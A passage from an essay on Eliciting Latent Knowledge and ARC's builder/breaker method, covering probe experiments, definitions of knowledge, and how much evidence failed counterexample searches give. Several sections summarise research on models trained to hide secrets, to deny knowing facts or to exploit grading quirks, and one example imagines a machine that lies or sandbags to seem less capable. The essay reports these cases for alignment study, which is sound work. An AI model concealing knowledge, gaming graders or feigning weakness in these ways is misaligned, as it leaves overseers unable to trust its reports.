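In the third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question. The model had to classify short texts by topic, and the prompt showed Alice answering earlier examples correctly except those about companies, which she got wrong on purpose because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. Two simpler methods that also work without labels mostly gave the right answer, although they had failed with Banana and with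 Alice's stated opinions.

The method was also sensitive to ordinary wording choices. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the probes were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to read each question literally. If a probe were detecting what the model knows, an instruction like this shouldn't matter.

A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations contained information about the right answer, but the consistency loss did not specifically favor a probe that used it. The builder therefore needs the labels that contrast-consistent search was meant to avoid. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) later tried to fix this failure by keeping the probe from picking up prominent but irrelevant features.

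Alice is the closest these experiments come to a human simulator, since the probe's output matches what somebody in the text believes. Farquhar and colleagues expect the same trouble with any method that searches for consistent beliefs. A model trained on internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many people and groups, and those will often be as consistent as its own. But Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to have found a representation of Alice's mind. In the experiment with her stated opinion, the probe might only have detected whether the prompt contained "positive" or "negative" twice or one of each. That explanation doesn't fit the experiment about companies, though others might.

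The experiments show that ordinary training of a simple probe does pick the wrong feature in a real network, which neither the SmartVault story nor the proof could show. They don't measure how often this would happen if an experimenter hadn't planted the distraction. They also used models from 2022 and earlier, so Demski's doubts about extending such results to far more capable systems would apply here too.

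### Models that keep secrets

Friedl and colleagues illustrate how to test directly for the human simulator, using a model that judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels code simple enough to judge without error, and the model learns from those labels. It then judges code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Only a model that learned to predict correctness, rather than the engineer's judgments, will report these flaws. The experimenters have to know about the flaws even though the engineer doesn't.

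Experimenters can know more than the labeller by planting the knowledge in a model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A second model, acting as auditor, then had to guess the fact. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) reports recovering such a secret word by inspecting the model's internal computation. But these models were trained to withhold a fact, whereas a human simulator isn't withholding anything. Extracting a planted secret therefore doesn't show that training on easy cases avoids producing a human simulator.

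*Spilling the Beans* (2025) comes closer to testing how honesty generalises. It trained models to admit mistakes on simple tasks, then tested whether they would admit to hidden objectives. The honesty carried over to situations very unlike the training cases. However, the hidden objectives were written into the models' instructions, and the paper cautions that objectives acquired through training might behave differently. The models also only had to repeat part of their instructions, with no translation needed, so the result gives little evidence about a predictor that represents the world very differently from us.

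*Split Personality Training* (2026) gave a model an "honest persona" that could be switched on to give a report. The researchers tried it on a model that Anthropic had taught to exploit invented quirks in how its answers were graded. The persona identified this behaviour with 96 per cent accuracy. When switched on in an empty conversation and asked about itself, it often listed the specific tricks. An outside observer couldn't have seen those tricks, so a reporter that only repeated an outsider's beliefs would have done much worse. This counts against human simulation in that one model, though the researchers concede that some reliance on shortcuts was unavoidable because another model had written the training data.

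Shortcuts are a problem for other results that look good for the builder. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained five models to answer wrongly, then trained probes to tell honest from dishonest answers on one set of questions and tested them on an unrelated set. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random dishonest example above a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the new questions, the probes scored above 0.99 for four of the five models. Before the extra training, the best probes on the same models had reached only 0.725 to 0.838. As the paper points out, the probes may therefore be detecting traces of the extra training that have little to do with honesty. People can also answer the questions in both sets, so a probe that tracked human opinion could have done well on either.

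*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with models that censor certain subjects, whose secrets nobody had planted for the experiment. The researchers trained Qwen models, which come from China, on examples of honest behaviour and, for comparison, on general chat examples unrelated to honesty. The general set also produced high honesty scores, but a version of it made with DeepSeek, another Chinese model, produced scores close to those of the untrained model. The researchers suggest that the original general set may have taught the models non-Chinese values, in which case the honesty score would have risen as a side effect of replacing one set of opinions with another.

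None of these results shows a reporter simulating a person in ARC's sense, and apart from the honest persona's success on one test model, none is much evidence against that possibility. The experiments mostly tested whether a model would disclose something it had learned to hide, or whether a probe worked on new questions of similar difficulty. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a few prompts are enough to get the secret out, success is better evidence that the test model is weak than that the method is strong.

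Some newer work more directly addresses the step from easy cases to hard ones. *Telling FIBS* (2026) examines whether probes trained on falsehoods that anyone can check against the surrounding text also catch falsehoods that only the model can recognise. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under supervision of varying quality, telling it each time how good the supervision is, and then asking for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would reward. A breaker could reply, as in the rounds on ELK, that the model might only learn to simulate a more careful person.

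## Whether the breaker needs clear definitions

A breaker can evidently find a counterexample without the definitions that a theorem needs. Christiano and colleagues found one without defining honesty or what it takes for a model to know something. Years later, Friedl and colleagues reached the same counterexample, but they had to define an honest answer before they could prove anything about honest answers.

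The difference comes from what the two sides claim. Suppose someone says that nobody in a certain room is tall. A single person of 2.10 metres refutes this, and nobody has to decide where tallness begins. If everyone in the room is under 1.50 metres, the claim is just as easy to defend. But if the tallest person is 1.83 metres, its defender has to say where the border is. Claims about a proposal x work the same way:

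breaker: there is a plausible world y in which x fails

builder: there is no plausible world y in which x fails

The breaker can pick a world in which the proposal fails by any reasonable definition of failure. The builder's claim covers every plausible world, inevitably including some where it is unclear whether the proposal fails. A breaker who claims that *no* proposal can work loses this advantage. Christiano has remarked that arguments for the impossibility of ELK very often involve murky cases, where it isn't clear whether the model knows the thing it fails to report.

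### Starting from clear cases

ARC's rules use this difference by counting only unambiguously wrong answers. Christiano expects the players will eventually have to rule on doubtful answers, but he thinks the progress needed to reach that point will resolve most of the ambiguity.

Peter Geach argued in a 1966 analysis of Plato's *Euthyphro* that people know many things that they express in words they can't define. In the dialogue, Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over a labourer's death and is sure that this is pious. Socrates asks him what piety is and rejects examples as an answer, because he wants the one feature that makes every pious act pious. Geach objected to the assumption that nobody can know a word applies to something without being able to give a general criterion for it. Other philosophers call this assumption the Socratic fallacy, though they dispute whether Socrates committed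 it. Geach added that a set of examples sometimes explains a word better than a formal definition does. By his reasoning, a breaker who can't define "theft" can still be certain that swapping the diamond for a fake is theft.

Christiano's own precedent is cryptography, whose history shows how far stories can go and what a definition adds. In 1979, Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman, the inventors of the RSA cipher, described a way to play poker over the telephone without a dealer. Each card is a number x, and a player locks it by computing

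xᵏ mod p

This is the remainder after dividing xᵏ by a large prime p that both players know. The player keeps the odd exponent k secret, and working out the card without k seemed very hard.

Richard Lipton then found a way to cheat without working out the card. Call x a square if some a² leaves remainder x when divided by p. Then xᵏ leaves the same remainder as (aᵏ)², so it is a square too. If x isn't a square, neither is any odd power of x. With p = 11, the squares are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. For k = 3, the card 4 becomes 9, which is a square, and the card 2 becomes 8, which isn't. A player can therefore look at a locked card and tell which half of the numbers it came from, which is an advantage if most of the aces are in one half.

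Lipton needed no definition of secrecy, since any poker player would agree that this was cheating. The claim that a cipher gives away *nothing* did need one. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali supplied it in 1982, in a paper on how to play this very game while hiding all partial information. Their notion, semantic security, means roughly that an eavesdropper learns nothing from an encrypted message that they couldn't have guessed without it. For every efficient eavesdropper A, there must be an efficient guesser A′ who sees only the message's length and does almost as well. For any property f of the message m, the difference

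Pr[A(Enc(m)) = f(m)] − Pr[A′(length of m) = f(m)]

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1 over any power of the key's length as the key grows.

Because f can be any property, a proof of semantic security rules out leaks that nobody has thought of. The definition also helped breakers. If anyone can encrypt with a public key and the same message always produces the same encrypted text, an eavesdropper who expects either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both and compare the results with the intercepted text. No cipher of this kind is semantically secure, so Goldwasser and Micali's cipher adds randomness.

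In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a similar history for interactive proofs, in which one party convinces another by answering questions. People reasoned with loose notions of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them formally. He concedes that most of theoretical computer science moves through this stage quickly, as cryptography did with the poker game. He attributes that partly to taste, because the field has become less willing to do work that is hard to formalise. He also notes that very few people work on alignment in his way, so alignment may not have been in this stage unusually long.

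### The case for clearing up the words first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has long given priority to clarifying concepts. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) calls this work deconfusion, meaning making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were also confused about infinity. He was no longer confused by twenty, although he was no cleverer than they had been, because he could learn concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

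Some alignment difficulties seem to arise only once a system is "reasoning about the real world", but Soares can't say what that phrase means. A program that reasons only about a Go board won't take over anything, however much computing power it has. The phrase can't mean that the system's picture of what is possible includes the actual universe, because ancient people reasoned perfectly well without any idea that equations might describe it. If it means that the system contains a small model of reality, he doesn't know why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard doesn't. A breaker can describe a system that clearly does or doesn't reason about the real world, but would need a definition to say at what point a proposal stops being safe.

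Soares's historical examples give some support to both sides. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena, guided by intuitions that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later put those intuitions into a few equations. Soares stresses that the equations let other people build on the work quickly, but Faraday made his discoveries without them. Soares also grants that outsiders had little to judge MIRI's progress by, because the arguments for it were abstract, demonstrations supported them only weakly, and MIRI had decided to keep the technical details private.

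Yudkowsky gives a different argument for precision in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a 2018 MIRI dialogue set in a world with aeroplanes but no calculus or Newtonian physics. Alfonso thinks a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing a spaceplane at it and correcting the course along the way. Beth, a mathematician, studies how a cannonball might circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever, which Alfonso finds irrelevant. She values the problem because people can be wrong about it. Somebody can say what the cannonball will do, somebody else can show that it will do something different, and they can then look for a way to change the design. She has also tried to explain to people with enormous flowcharts of gears and rudders why their rockets may miss. They reply that their rockets won't do that, and their designs are too vague for anyone to show otherwise.

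ARC's rules remove part of this problem. Alfonso asks Beth to prove that no rocket with steering fins will reach the Moon. Under the worst-case standard, she would only need to describe one plausible way for such a rocket to miss. But she would still need to know which ways of missing are plausible, and her world lacks the mathematics to tell. She admits that nobody there can even prove that a realistic rocket won't fly around the Earth in a perfect square. A breaker who is confused enough can't tell a good counterexample from an absurd one. However, *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that theory alone would not have been enough to reach the Moon, since many of the other problems were at least as difficult.

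#### When a precise definition is the wrong one

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, tells the story of a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made tiny, useless ones. They switched to rewarding total weight, and it made lumps of steel. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good stand-in for what you want when somebody optimises for it. The planners had defined both measures clearly, but the factory exploited the difference between what they measured and useful nails.

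Wentworth therefore looks for what he calls true names, mathematical formulations that keep their intended meaning even under heavy optimisation. He imagines electronic equipment that leaks radio signals. Its designers ensure the leak has zero correlation with the secret signals inside, but an adversary still extracts information from it using subtler statistics.

A toy case shows how that can happen. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leak Y be X². The average of X is 0 and so is the average of X × Y, which makes the correlation zero. But whenever the leak is 0, the adversary knows the secret exactly. The designers should have required zero mutual information, defined as

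I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

with the sum running over all pairs of values. In the toy case this comes to about 0.92 bits, and knowing the secret completely would take 1.58. Mutual information is zero only when the leak and the secret are independent, and then no statistical method can extract anything.

A commenter objected that nobody could confirm a value of exactly zero, since even two independent coins may look related in a finite sample. Wentworth answered that Goodhart's law isn't about small errors, because if a measure is always within ε of the true value, the option that scores best on it is at most 2ε worse than the best option available. The number of nails failed as a measure because it was far from tracking usefulness when the nails were tiny. But he accepted another reader's point that precision wasn't what mattered most about a true name, and changed "precise"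 to "robust" in his description.

Builders sometimes succeed without a true name. In a one-time pad, the sender combines each letter of a message with a random letter that only the sender and receiver know. This was obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. Wentworth grants that alignment might turn out the same way. But people repeatedly made disastrous mistakes with encryption because it's hard to see which parts of a scheme its security depends on. The one-time pad, for example, is secure only if nobody uses the same random letters twice.

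### Finding the words by playing

Demski suggests in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the two approaches can belong to one game, in which plans and objections are very informal early on and very formal later. If the breaker can defeat the whole idea informally, nobody needs to define its terms. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, Demski takes this as a good sign. It suggests that the plan is plausible as far as it goes, and that the players can't judge it properly until someone states it more exactly. He thinks most of Alfonso's mistakes come from not understanding this game.

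Playing the game also shows which words need clearer definitions. In Demski's experience, the same ones keep coming up, including "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs". He proposes playing with the goal of preventing an AI catastrophe until you have a vague but plausible plan in plain English. You then ask which terms you would have to define before you could fill in the details or judge the plan, and whether your definitions rely on other terms that confuse you.

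He recommends doing this for the whole problem before choosing a part to work on. The field has a list of familiar subproblems but no plan that combines them, so a solution to one may not fit. For now, he would state the subproblems informally, because that leaves room for more than one formal version.

Demski doesn't think that Wentworth's true names are exactly wrong, but he finds that the idea sounds like magic, and that it is too restrictive. His example is the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor. An ordinary maximiser takes whichever action it scores highest. A quantilizer starts from a range of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as those a person might take, each with its own probability. It keeps the best-scoring fraction q of this range and picks from it at random. This can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so

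expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from the original range / q

If a person has a one in a million chance of doing something catastrophic, and q is 1 per cent, the quantilizer's chance is at most 1 in 10,000.

The proof doesn't require a definition of "catastrophic", because the inequality holds for every measure of harm that is never negative. A breaker therefore can't refute it by finding a borderline catastrophe. The definition of semantic security avoids a similar problem by covering every property an eavesdropper might care about. A builder who makes a claim about every case can sometimes avoid choosing a definition by proving the claim for every definition.

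The quantilizer isn't a true name in Wentworth's sense, because its guarantee fails under heavy optimisation. As q approaches 0, it turns into a maximiser and the bound becomes useless. Demski still says it illustrates the right way to work, because the theory defines how much optimisation is too much and avoids it. That leaves the breaker to attack the assumptions. Small chances of catastrophe add up if the quantilizer makes many choices, and it may be impossible to tell whether one in a million or one in a thousand of the original actions is catastrophic.

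### When a model knows something

Someone applying Demski's exercise to ELK would pick out the word "knows". Christiano has called the lack of a clear definition for this word the main way ELK itself isn't well defined, and has said he'd love to fix it. In his rough working definition, a model knows the value of X if it behaves differently depending on X, and does so to get a lower loss. A reader told him that a solution to ELK might follow quite easily from a good definition of knowledge. Christiano agreed that this was possible and a good reason to look for such a definition.

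Even the rough definition may help the builder. Most of the breaker's counterexamples assume that honest translation is far harder than simulating a person. But under this definition, an honest reporter only has to translate what the predictor uses. Christiano sees some hope that this would limit the reporter's complexity to that of the relevant part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends on the human's model. Training the two together might then take only slightly more resources than training the predictor alone.

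Alex Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, tried to define knowledge in terms of physics by asking what it would mean for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed physical system. He gave a practical reason for wanting a definition in a discussion under *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*. If his robot vacuum cleaner had unexpectedly learned a sophisticated theory of human psychology, he might want to switch it off. He couldn't rely on questioning it or offering it bets, because a deceptive machine could lie, or lose money now to seem less intelligent. He wanted a definition he could apply by looking at the machine's internals.

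Flint tried four definitions of knowledge and found a counterexample to each. The first was that a region gains knowledge as it comes to look more like the whole system. But a map in a computer's memory is a string of zeros and ones that looks nothing like the coastline it describes. The second was mutual information. Light that has bounced off people also hits rocks and changes the state of their electrons, so by this definition a rock accumulates a great deal of knowledge about human affairs. The third counted only information in a digital layer, such as the bits in a computer, which excluded the rock's electrons. It implied that a video camera left running knows much more than a person, although a person is far better at building models of the world and acting on them.

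For the fourth, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint connected knowledge with action and illustrated the connection with go-karts. One kart's computer analyzes the track ahead and prepares for a right-hand bend. If we could freeze the world at the last moment and swap in a left-hand bend, the kart would take it worse than if it had been approaching a left-hand bend all along. A simpler kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. The swap makes no difference to this kart, even if it carries a recorder that stores everything its sensors detect. In general, the more such a swap harms a machine's performance, the more the machine knows about its surroundings.

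The counterexample is a ship whose crew make an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone can use the map, so nobody's actions ever depend on it. By the fourth definition, no knowledge was building up on board, which Flint thought was strange to say of people drawing a correct map. One reader replied that Flint's argument would also apply to the simple kart, since someone could retrieve its recorder and find accurate data. Another thought that we say the ship had knowledge because we expect somebody to be able to read maps, and that any definition capturing this would need a model of who might read them.

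### Two thefts

Two invented thefts from the SmartVault show when these disagreements matter to a breaker. In the first, a thief takes the diamond at night and puts a painted screen in front of the camera, leaving a narrow strip of the real wall visible. When the diamond is on its pedestal, the morning sun shines through it and throws a fleck of light on this strip, too faint for people to notice. The predictor marks the diamond's location on a grid of memory cells laid out like the building. After the theft, the marks are at the thief's hiding place, so the predictor correctly forecasts a morning without the fleck. The reporter still answers that the diamond is on its pedestal.

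In the second theft, the screen covers the camera's whole view, so the footage looks the same wherever the diamond is. The predictor's memory also holds last night's readings from a vibration sensor in the floor. An expert could tell from those readings that somebody had carried the diamond away, but the predictor never uses them. The reporter gives the same answer as before.

| What "the predictor knows where the diamond is" means | First theft | Second theft |
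|---|---|---|
| Its state resembles the building | yes | no |
| Its state carries information about the diamond | yes | yes |
| Its digital memory carries information about the diamond | yes | yes |
| It would do worse if someone secretly moved the diamond | yes | no |
| It uses the diamond's position to lower its loss | yes | no |

The first theft is a counterexample under all five definitions, so the breaker doesn't have to choose one. In the second theft, the reporter withholds something the predictor knows under two of the definitions, and makes an honest mistake under the other three. Christiano's working definition, in the last row, is one of those three, so the second theft isn't a counterexample by his standard. But the owner would surely want to hear about the vibrations, and a reporter could satisfy Christiano's definition without mentioning them.

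### Giving up the theory or the counterexample

Philosophers have had similar trouble defining human knowledge. On a traditional account, you know something if you believe it, it is true, and you have good reason to believe it. Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and well supported, but most philosophers agree that he doesn't *know* it. Gettier offered no definition of his own. Philosophers have proposed many since, but none has won general agreement.

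Similarly, suppose the SmartVault's predictor mistakes a shadow for a thief and concludes that the diamond is gone. The conclusion is right, but only because a different thief came in through the floor. By Gettier's standard, the predictor doesn't know that the diamond is gone, but the owner still wants the reporter to pass on its conclusion. So a definition of knowledge that satisfied philosophers might still be the wrong one for ELK.

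In *What Good Are Counterexamples?* (2003), Brian Weatherson argued that people's intuitions about unusual cases are unreliable in many areas. A simple, systematic theory that is right about most cases can be better than a complicated one that respects every intuition. On this view, perhaps philosophers should have kept the traditional account of knowledge and tried to explain why Gettier's stories mislead people.

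One of Flint's readers thought that mutual information was basically the right definition of knowledge, and accepted that a rock holds knowledge of human affairs, which someone could recover by examining it for long enough. Flint replied that he was interested in information a machine could act on. He was much less worried by a vacuum cleaner that had merely recorded videos of people than by one that had learned psychology from them. He could therefore reject the definition because it didn't suit his purpose, without relying on how people use the word "knowledge".

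The first theft is also fairly safe from Weatherson's argument. Even if the best theory of knowledge implied that the predictor didn't know where the diamond was, the predictor's forecast would still depend on the diamond's position, and the owner would still have received a false answer. The breaker could describe this failure without using the word "know". The breaker can't do the same for the second theft, because the whole dispute there is about what to call the unused readings.

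Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, argues that knowledge goes away when the odds are long. On that view, a predictor that gives theft a 97 per cent chance might know about the theft for the purposes of one bet but not another. ELK's players can largely avoid this complication by comparing answers. When the chance of theft is 97 per cent, "the diamond is probably gone" is a better answer than "the diamond is safe", whatever the owner has at stake.

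A builder can also escape a counterexample by changing what a word means. Imre Lakatos examined this in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue set in an imaginary classroom. The class discusses Leonhard Euler's conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

V − E + F = 2

For a cube, V − E + F is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside, it is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One pupil protests that this object is a monster, not a real polyhedron, and defines polyhedra to exclude it. Another pupil then joins two tetrahedra along an edge, which gives 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, and the first pupil tightens the definition again. Lakatos called this monster-barring. It always saves the conjecture but teaches nobody why the conjecture is true.

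He preferred to look at the proof. Augustin-Louis Cauchy had argued for the formula by removing one face of a polyhedron and stretching the rest out flat. This fails for the hollow cube, because removing a face leaves its inner and outer surfaces unconnected. The proof therefore gives a reason to restrict the formula to solids that can be flattened in this way, beyond the need to exclude the hollow cube.

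An ELK builder could bar monsters by insisting that a predictor doesn't know where the diamond is if it stores the position as a pattern across a billion variables. Many of the breaker's counterexamples would then count as honest mistakes, but the diamond would be no safer. To guard against something similar, Christiano wants to restate the problem openly if someone finds a case in which honest reporting is impossible, rather than quietly narrow it to the solvable cases. A builder who adopts his working definition of knowledge should be equally open that it permits a reporter to say nothing about evidence the predictor has stored but never used.

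## What it proves when no counterexample is found

Even if the builder never changes a definition to escape a counterexample, the breaker may eventually be unable to find another one. Christiano and colleagues hoped the game would end in one of two ways. The players might find a solution to ELK that appears to work on paper, which people could then start testing in practice. Or they might find a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of, which would undermine the intuition that ELK ought to be possible.

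In *My research methodology*, Christiano counts both endings as victories. When he has plenty of failure stories and no new algorithms, he tries to combine the stories into one account of why alignment could be impossible, which might also identify some fact about the world that any working method would have to rely on. He finds that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one. He mentions one hard exception, P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Nobody has answered it, but researchers have results that help explain why it is so hard.

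In both endings, the players stop because they can't think of anything else, which isn't a proof. Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety, but at best convincing arguments and "some years of trying-and-failing to find a plausible failure story". Experiments could still reveal failures that nobody had foreseen or, more realistically, places where a real system doesn't quite match the version on paper. His estimate of 25 to 50 per cent was for the chance of finding a strategy that *looks* as if it works in this sense, not the chance that such a strategy would work.

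### How much a failed search is worth

Call a proposal sound if it has no counterexample. Let p be the probability that a proposal is sound before anybody attacks it, and d the chance that one search finds a counterexample if there is one. A sound proposal survives every search. A flawed one survives n independent searches with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a proposal is sound after n failed searches is:

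P(sound | n failed searches) = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − d)ⁿ]

Suppose one proposal in ten is sound and each search has an even chance of finding an existing flaw. Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 are sound and 900 are flawed. Each search halves the number of flawed proposals remaining, so about 28 remain after five searches. A proposal that survives all five is sound with probability 100/128, or 0.78.

Now suppose that a fifth of the flawed proposals have a flaw that no breaker can see. These 180 survive every search. Five searches reduce the other 720 to about 22, so only 100 of the roughly 302 survivors are sound, and the probability falls to 0.33. If b is the share of flawed proposals whose flaw is invisible, the formula becomes:

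P(sound | n failed searches) = p / [p + (1 − p)(b + (1 − b)(1 − d)ⁿ)]

As n grows, (1 − d)ⁿ approaches zero but b stays the same, so the probability cannot exceed p / [p + (1 − p)b]. With these numbers, the limit is just under 0.36.

| Failed searches | Breakers can see every flaw | A fifth of flawed proposals have an invisible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
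| 10 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | 0.36 |

After ten searches, a thousand more would barely change the last column. The limit rises only if we start with better proposals or reduce the number of flaws that nobody can see. For ELK, there is little reason to start with a high p, because when the Alignment Research Center announced its contest, it could describe a case that defeated every training strategy it had thought of so far.

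### Breakers who think alike

A failed search is evidence that a proposal is sound only if the search could have found a flaw. Suppose ten breakers have read the same report, learned the same counterexamples and got used to imagining predictors as Bayes nets. They will tend to look for flaws in the same places, so if one of them misses a flaw, the others probably will too. The formula treats their searches as ten independent tests, but together they may provide little more evidence than one.

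The builder can make this worse without meaning to. Each repair removes a weakness the breaker has pointed out, so any remaining flaws are likely to be where the breaker doesn't look. The share of invisible flaws may therefore be higher in proposals that have been through many rounds than in first drafts.

Flaws that are difficult but possible to find have a milder effect. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, with a 0.9 probability of being found in each search, and the other half are difficult, with a probability of 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but after five failed searches the probability that the proposal is sound is only 0.27, because most proposals that survive have difficult flaws. After fifty, it is 0.98. More searching therefore helps rule out difficult flaws but not invisible ones, and a breaker who has found nothing can't tell which kind might be left.

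A second group of breakers with different habits can raise the limit. If each group is unable to break a fifth of the flawed proposals, and these failures are independent, only one flawed proposal in 25 escapes both groups and the limit rises from 0.36 to 0.74. If both groups fail on the same proposals, the limit stays at 0.36, however many people are in the second group. AI systems might provide some of this variety. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a model took about 60 hours to find a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review.

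Christiano and colleagues tried other simple test cases besides the Bayes net and found that similar counterexamples applied to all of them. This makes it less likely that the counterexamples depend on one way of picturing the predictor, although the same few people chose all the test cases.

Blind spots also weaken the pessimistic conclusion drawn when a test case defeats every known algorithm. That result suggests the problem is impossible only if the builders could have found a working algorithm had one existed. In ARC's contest, most entrants proposed approaches that ARC had already considered, which suggests that builders tend to think alike and gives a reason to doubt that their failures were independent.

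### Sixty-nine ciphers

Nobody has a record of how often alignment proposals that survived a search turned out to be flawed, but cryptographers have such a record for ciphers. In 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) posted 69 complete submissions to a competition for encryption and signature schemes that would resist quantum computers, and anyone could try to break them. *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) reports that people had attacked 8 of them by the end of that year, within days of their publication.

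Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, tracked all 69 schemes. By the end of the first round, in January 2019, cryptographers had broken 21. By November 2023, they had broken another 12 of the remaining 48, for a total of 33, or 48 per cent. A public search lasting about a year found 21 of the 33 schemes known by 2023 to be flawed, so d was at most 64 per cent, and lower if other schemes have undiscovered flaws. A scheme that survived the first round had at least a one in four chance of being insecure.

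Bernstein compared this with the hypothesis that at least 90 per cent of schemes still unbroken after a round of public review are secure. The argument he gave for that hypothesis was "Come on, how long does attack development take?"

Expert selection among the survivors didn't help either. NIST chose 28 of the original schemes for the second round, and cryptographers have since broken 10 of those, compared with 2 of the 20 it dropped. Bernstein calculated that a random choice would have had less than a 1 in 100 chance of doing so badly. He suggested that NIST may have put more weight on speed than on security, and that faster schemes may be weaker. Alternatively, NIST's choices may have attracted more attacks, in which case the dropped schemes look safer partly because fewer people searched them for flaws.

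Bernstein helped to design several of the entries and has long criticised NIST, so he is not a neutral observer. But he does warn that his calculation treats the failures as independent, when they weren't. Four of the ten broken schemes were built on the same kind of error-correcting code, and cryptographers broke all four at once. A flaw in an idea that several proposals share can break all of them, even if their details differ.

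### Eleven years before a break

Another of the ten was SIKE, a way for two computers to agree on a secret key. It relied on SIDH, a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. In a 2023 talk, Castryck and Decru listed the earlier attacks, including general searches that were far too slow to matter, an attack on versions with unbalanced parameters, and an attack on people who reused an SIDH key. None of the earlier attacks broke SIKE, whose design allowed long-term keys.

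On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round. On 30 July, Castryck and Decru (2022) published a program in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* that could recover the secret key without a quantum computer. The same day, Doge Protocol (2022) relayed the news in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, a post on the competition's public forum, that breaking SIKE's smallest recommended version had taken about an hour on a single processor core. An improved program needed about ten minutes. Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a smaller practice version. Sutherland (2022) reported in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that the new program broke it in under five minutes and the largest recommended version in about 20 hours.

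The attack drew on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before SIDH was proposed. The theorem was therefore in print throughout the scheme's life, but the people attacking SIDH had not connected that part of geometry with their problem. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently reported a similar attack. Eleven years without a break had looked like strong evidence that the scheme was secure, but the flaw was probably more hidden than difficult until someone made that connection.

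### Where ciphers and alignment proposals differ

Bernstein could count the broken ciphers because "broken" had a fairly exact meaning. Each submission had to name the security property it promised. He counted a submission as broken if someone had publicly shown that violating this property was easier than finding a key for AES-128, a standard cipher, by trial and error. He used each scheme's smallest proposed parameters and treated doubtful cases as unbroken.

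His total still covers very different failures. One attack recovered the secret of a scheme called Edon-K in less than a minute. Another scheme, EMBLEM, missed the target by an estimated 7 bits, so an attack would take about 1/128 of the required work. Picnic's designers produced a new version that avoided the attack and stayed in the competition.

An alignment breaker has no such target. A counterexample to an ELK proposal succeeds only if people agree that the story is plausible and that the model knows its answer is wrong. The proposals are also harder to attack than the ciphers were, because the ciphers came with full specifications and anyone could run an attack to see if it worked, while an ELK proposal describes how to train systems that don't exist yet. Both differences suggest that alignment breakers will miss more flaws than cryptographers did.

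In another respect, an ELK breaker has the easier job. Castryck and Decru had to find a method of recovering the key, while ARC's breaker only has to describe a plausible world in which the proposal fails. By that standard, someone could have defeated SIDH in 2011 by supposing that the mathematical problem behind it could be solved quickly. The same kind of assumption would defeat nearly every cipher in use, since nobody has proved that the problems behind them are hard.

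Cryptographers openly assume that a problem is hard, rather than treating failed attacks as proof, and then see whether anyone can refute the assumption. Christiano's method similarly adds an assumption about the world and throws out the stories that violate it. A proposal that survives only because of such an assumption is in the position SIKE was in before it was broken in July 2022. One reason to rely on the proposal is that nobody has refuted the assumption, and the history of ciphers shows how often that reason fails. We can't use that history to estimate a failure rate for alignment proposals, because the assumptions and the people testing them are too different.

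### Safety margins

When a breaker has tried for a while without success, Christiano next asks why failure stories seem impossible and tries to write an argument that there can't be any. Unlike a list of failed attacks, such an argument at least shows what the proposal depends on. From this stage on, he expects experiments to increasingly replace theory.

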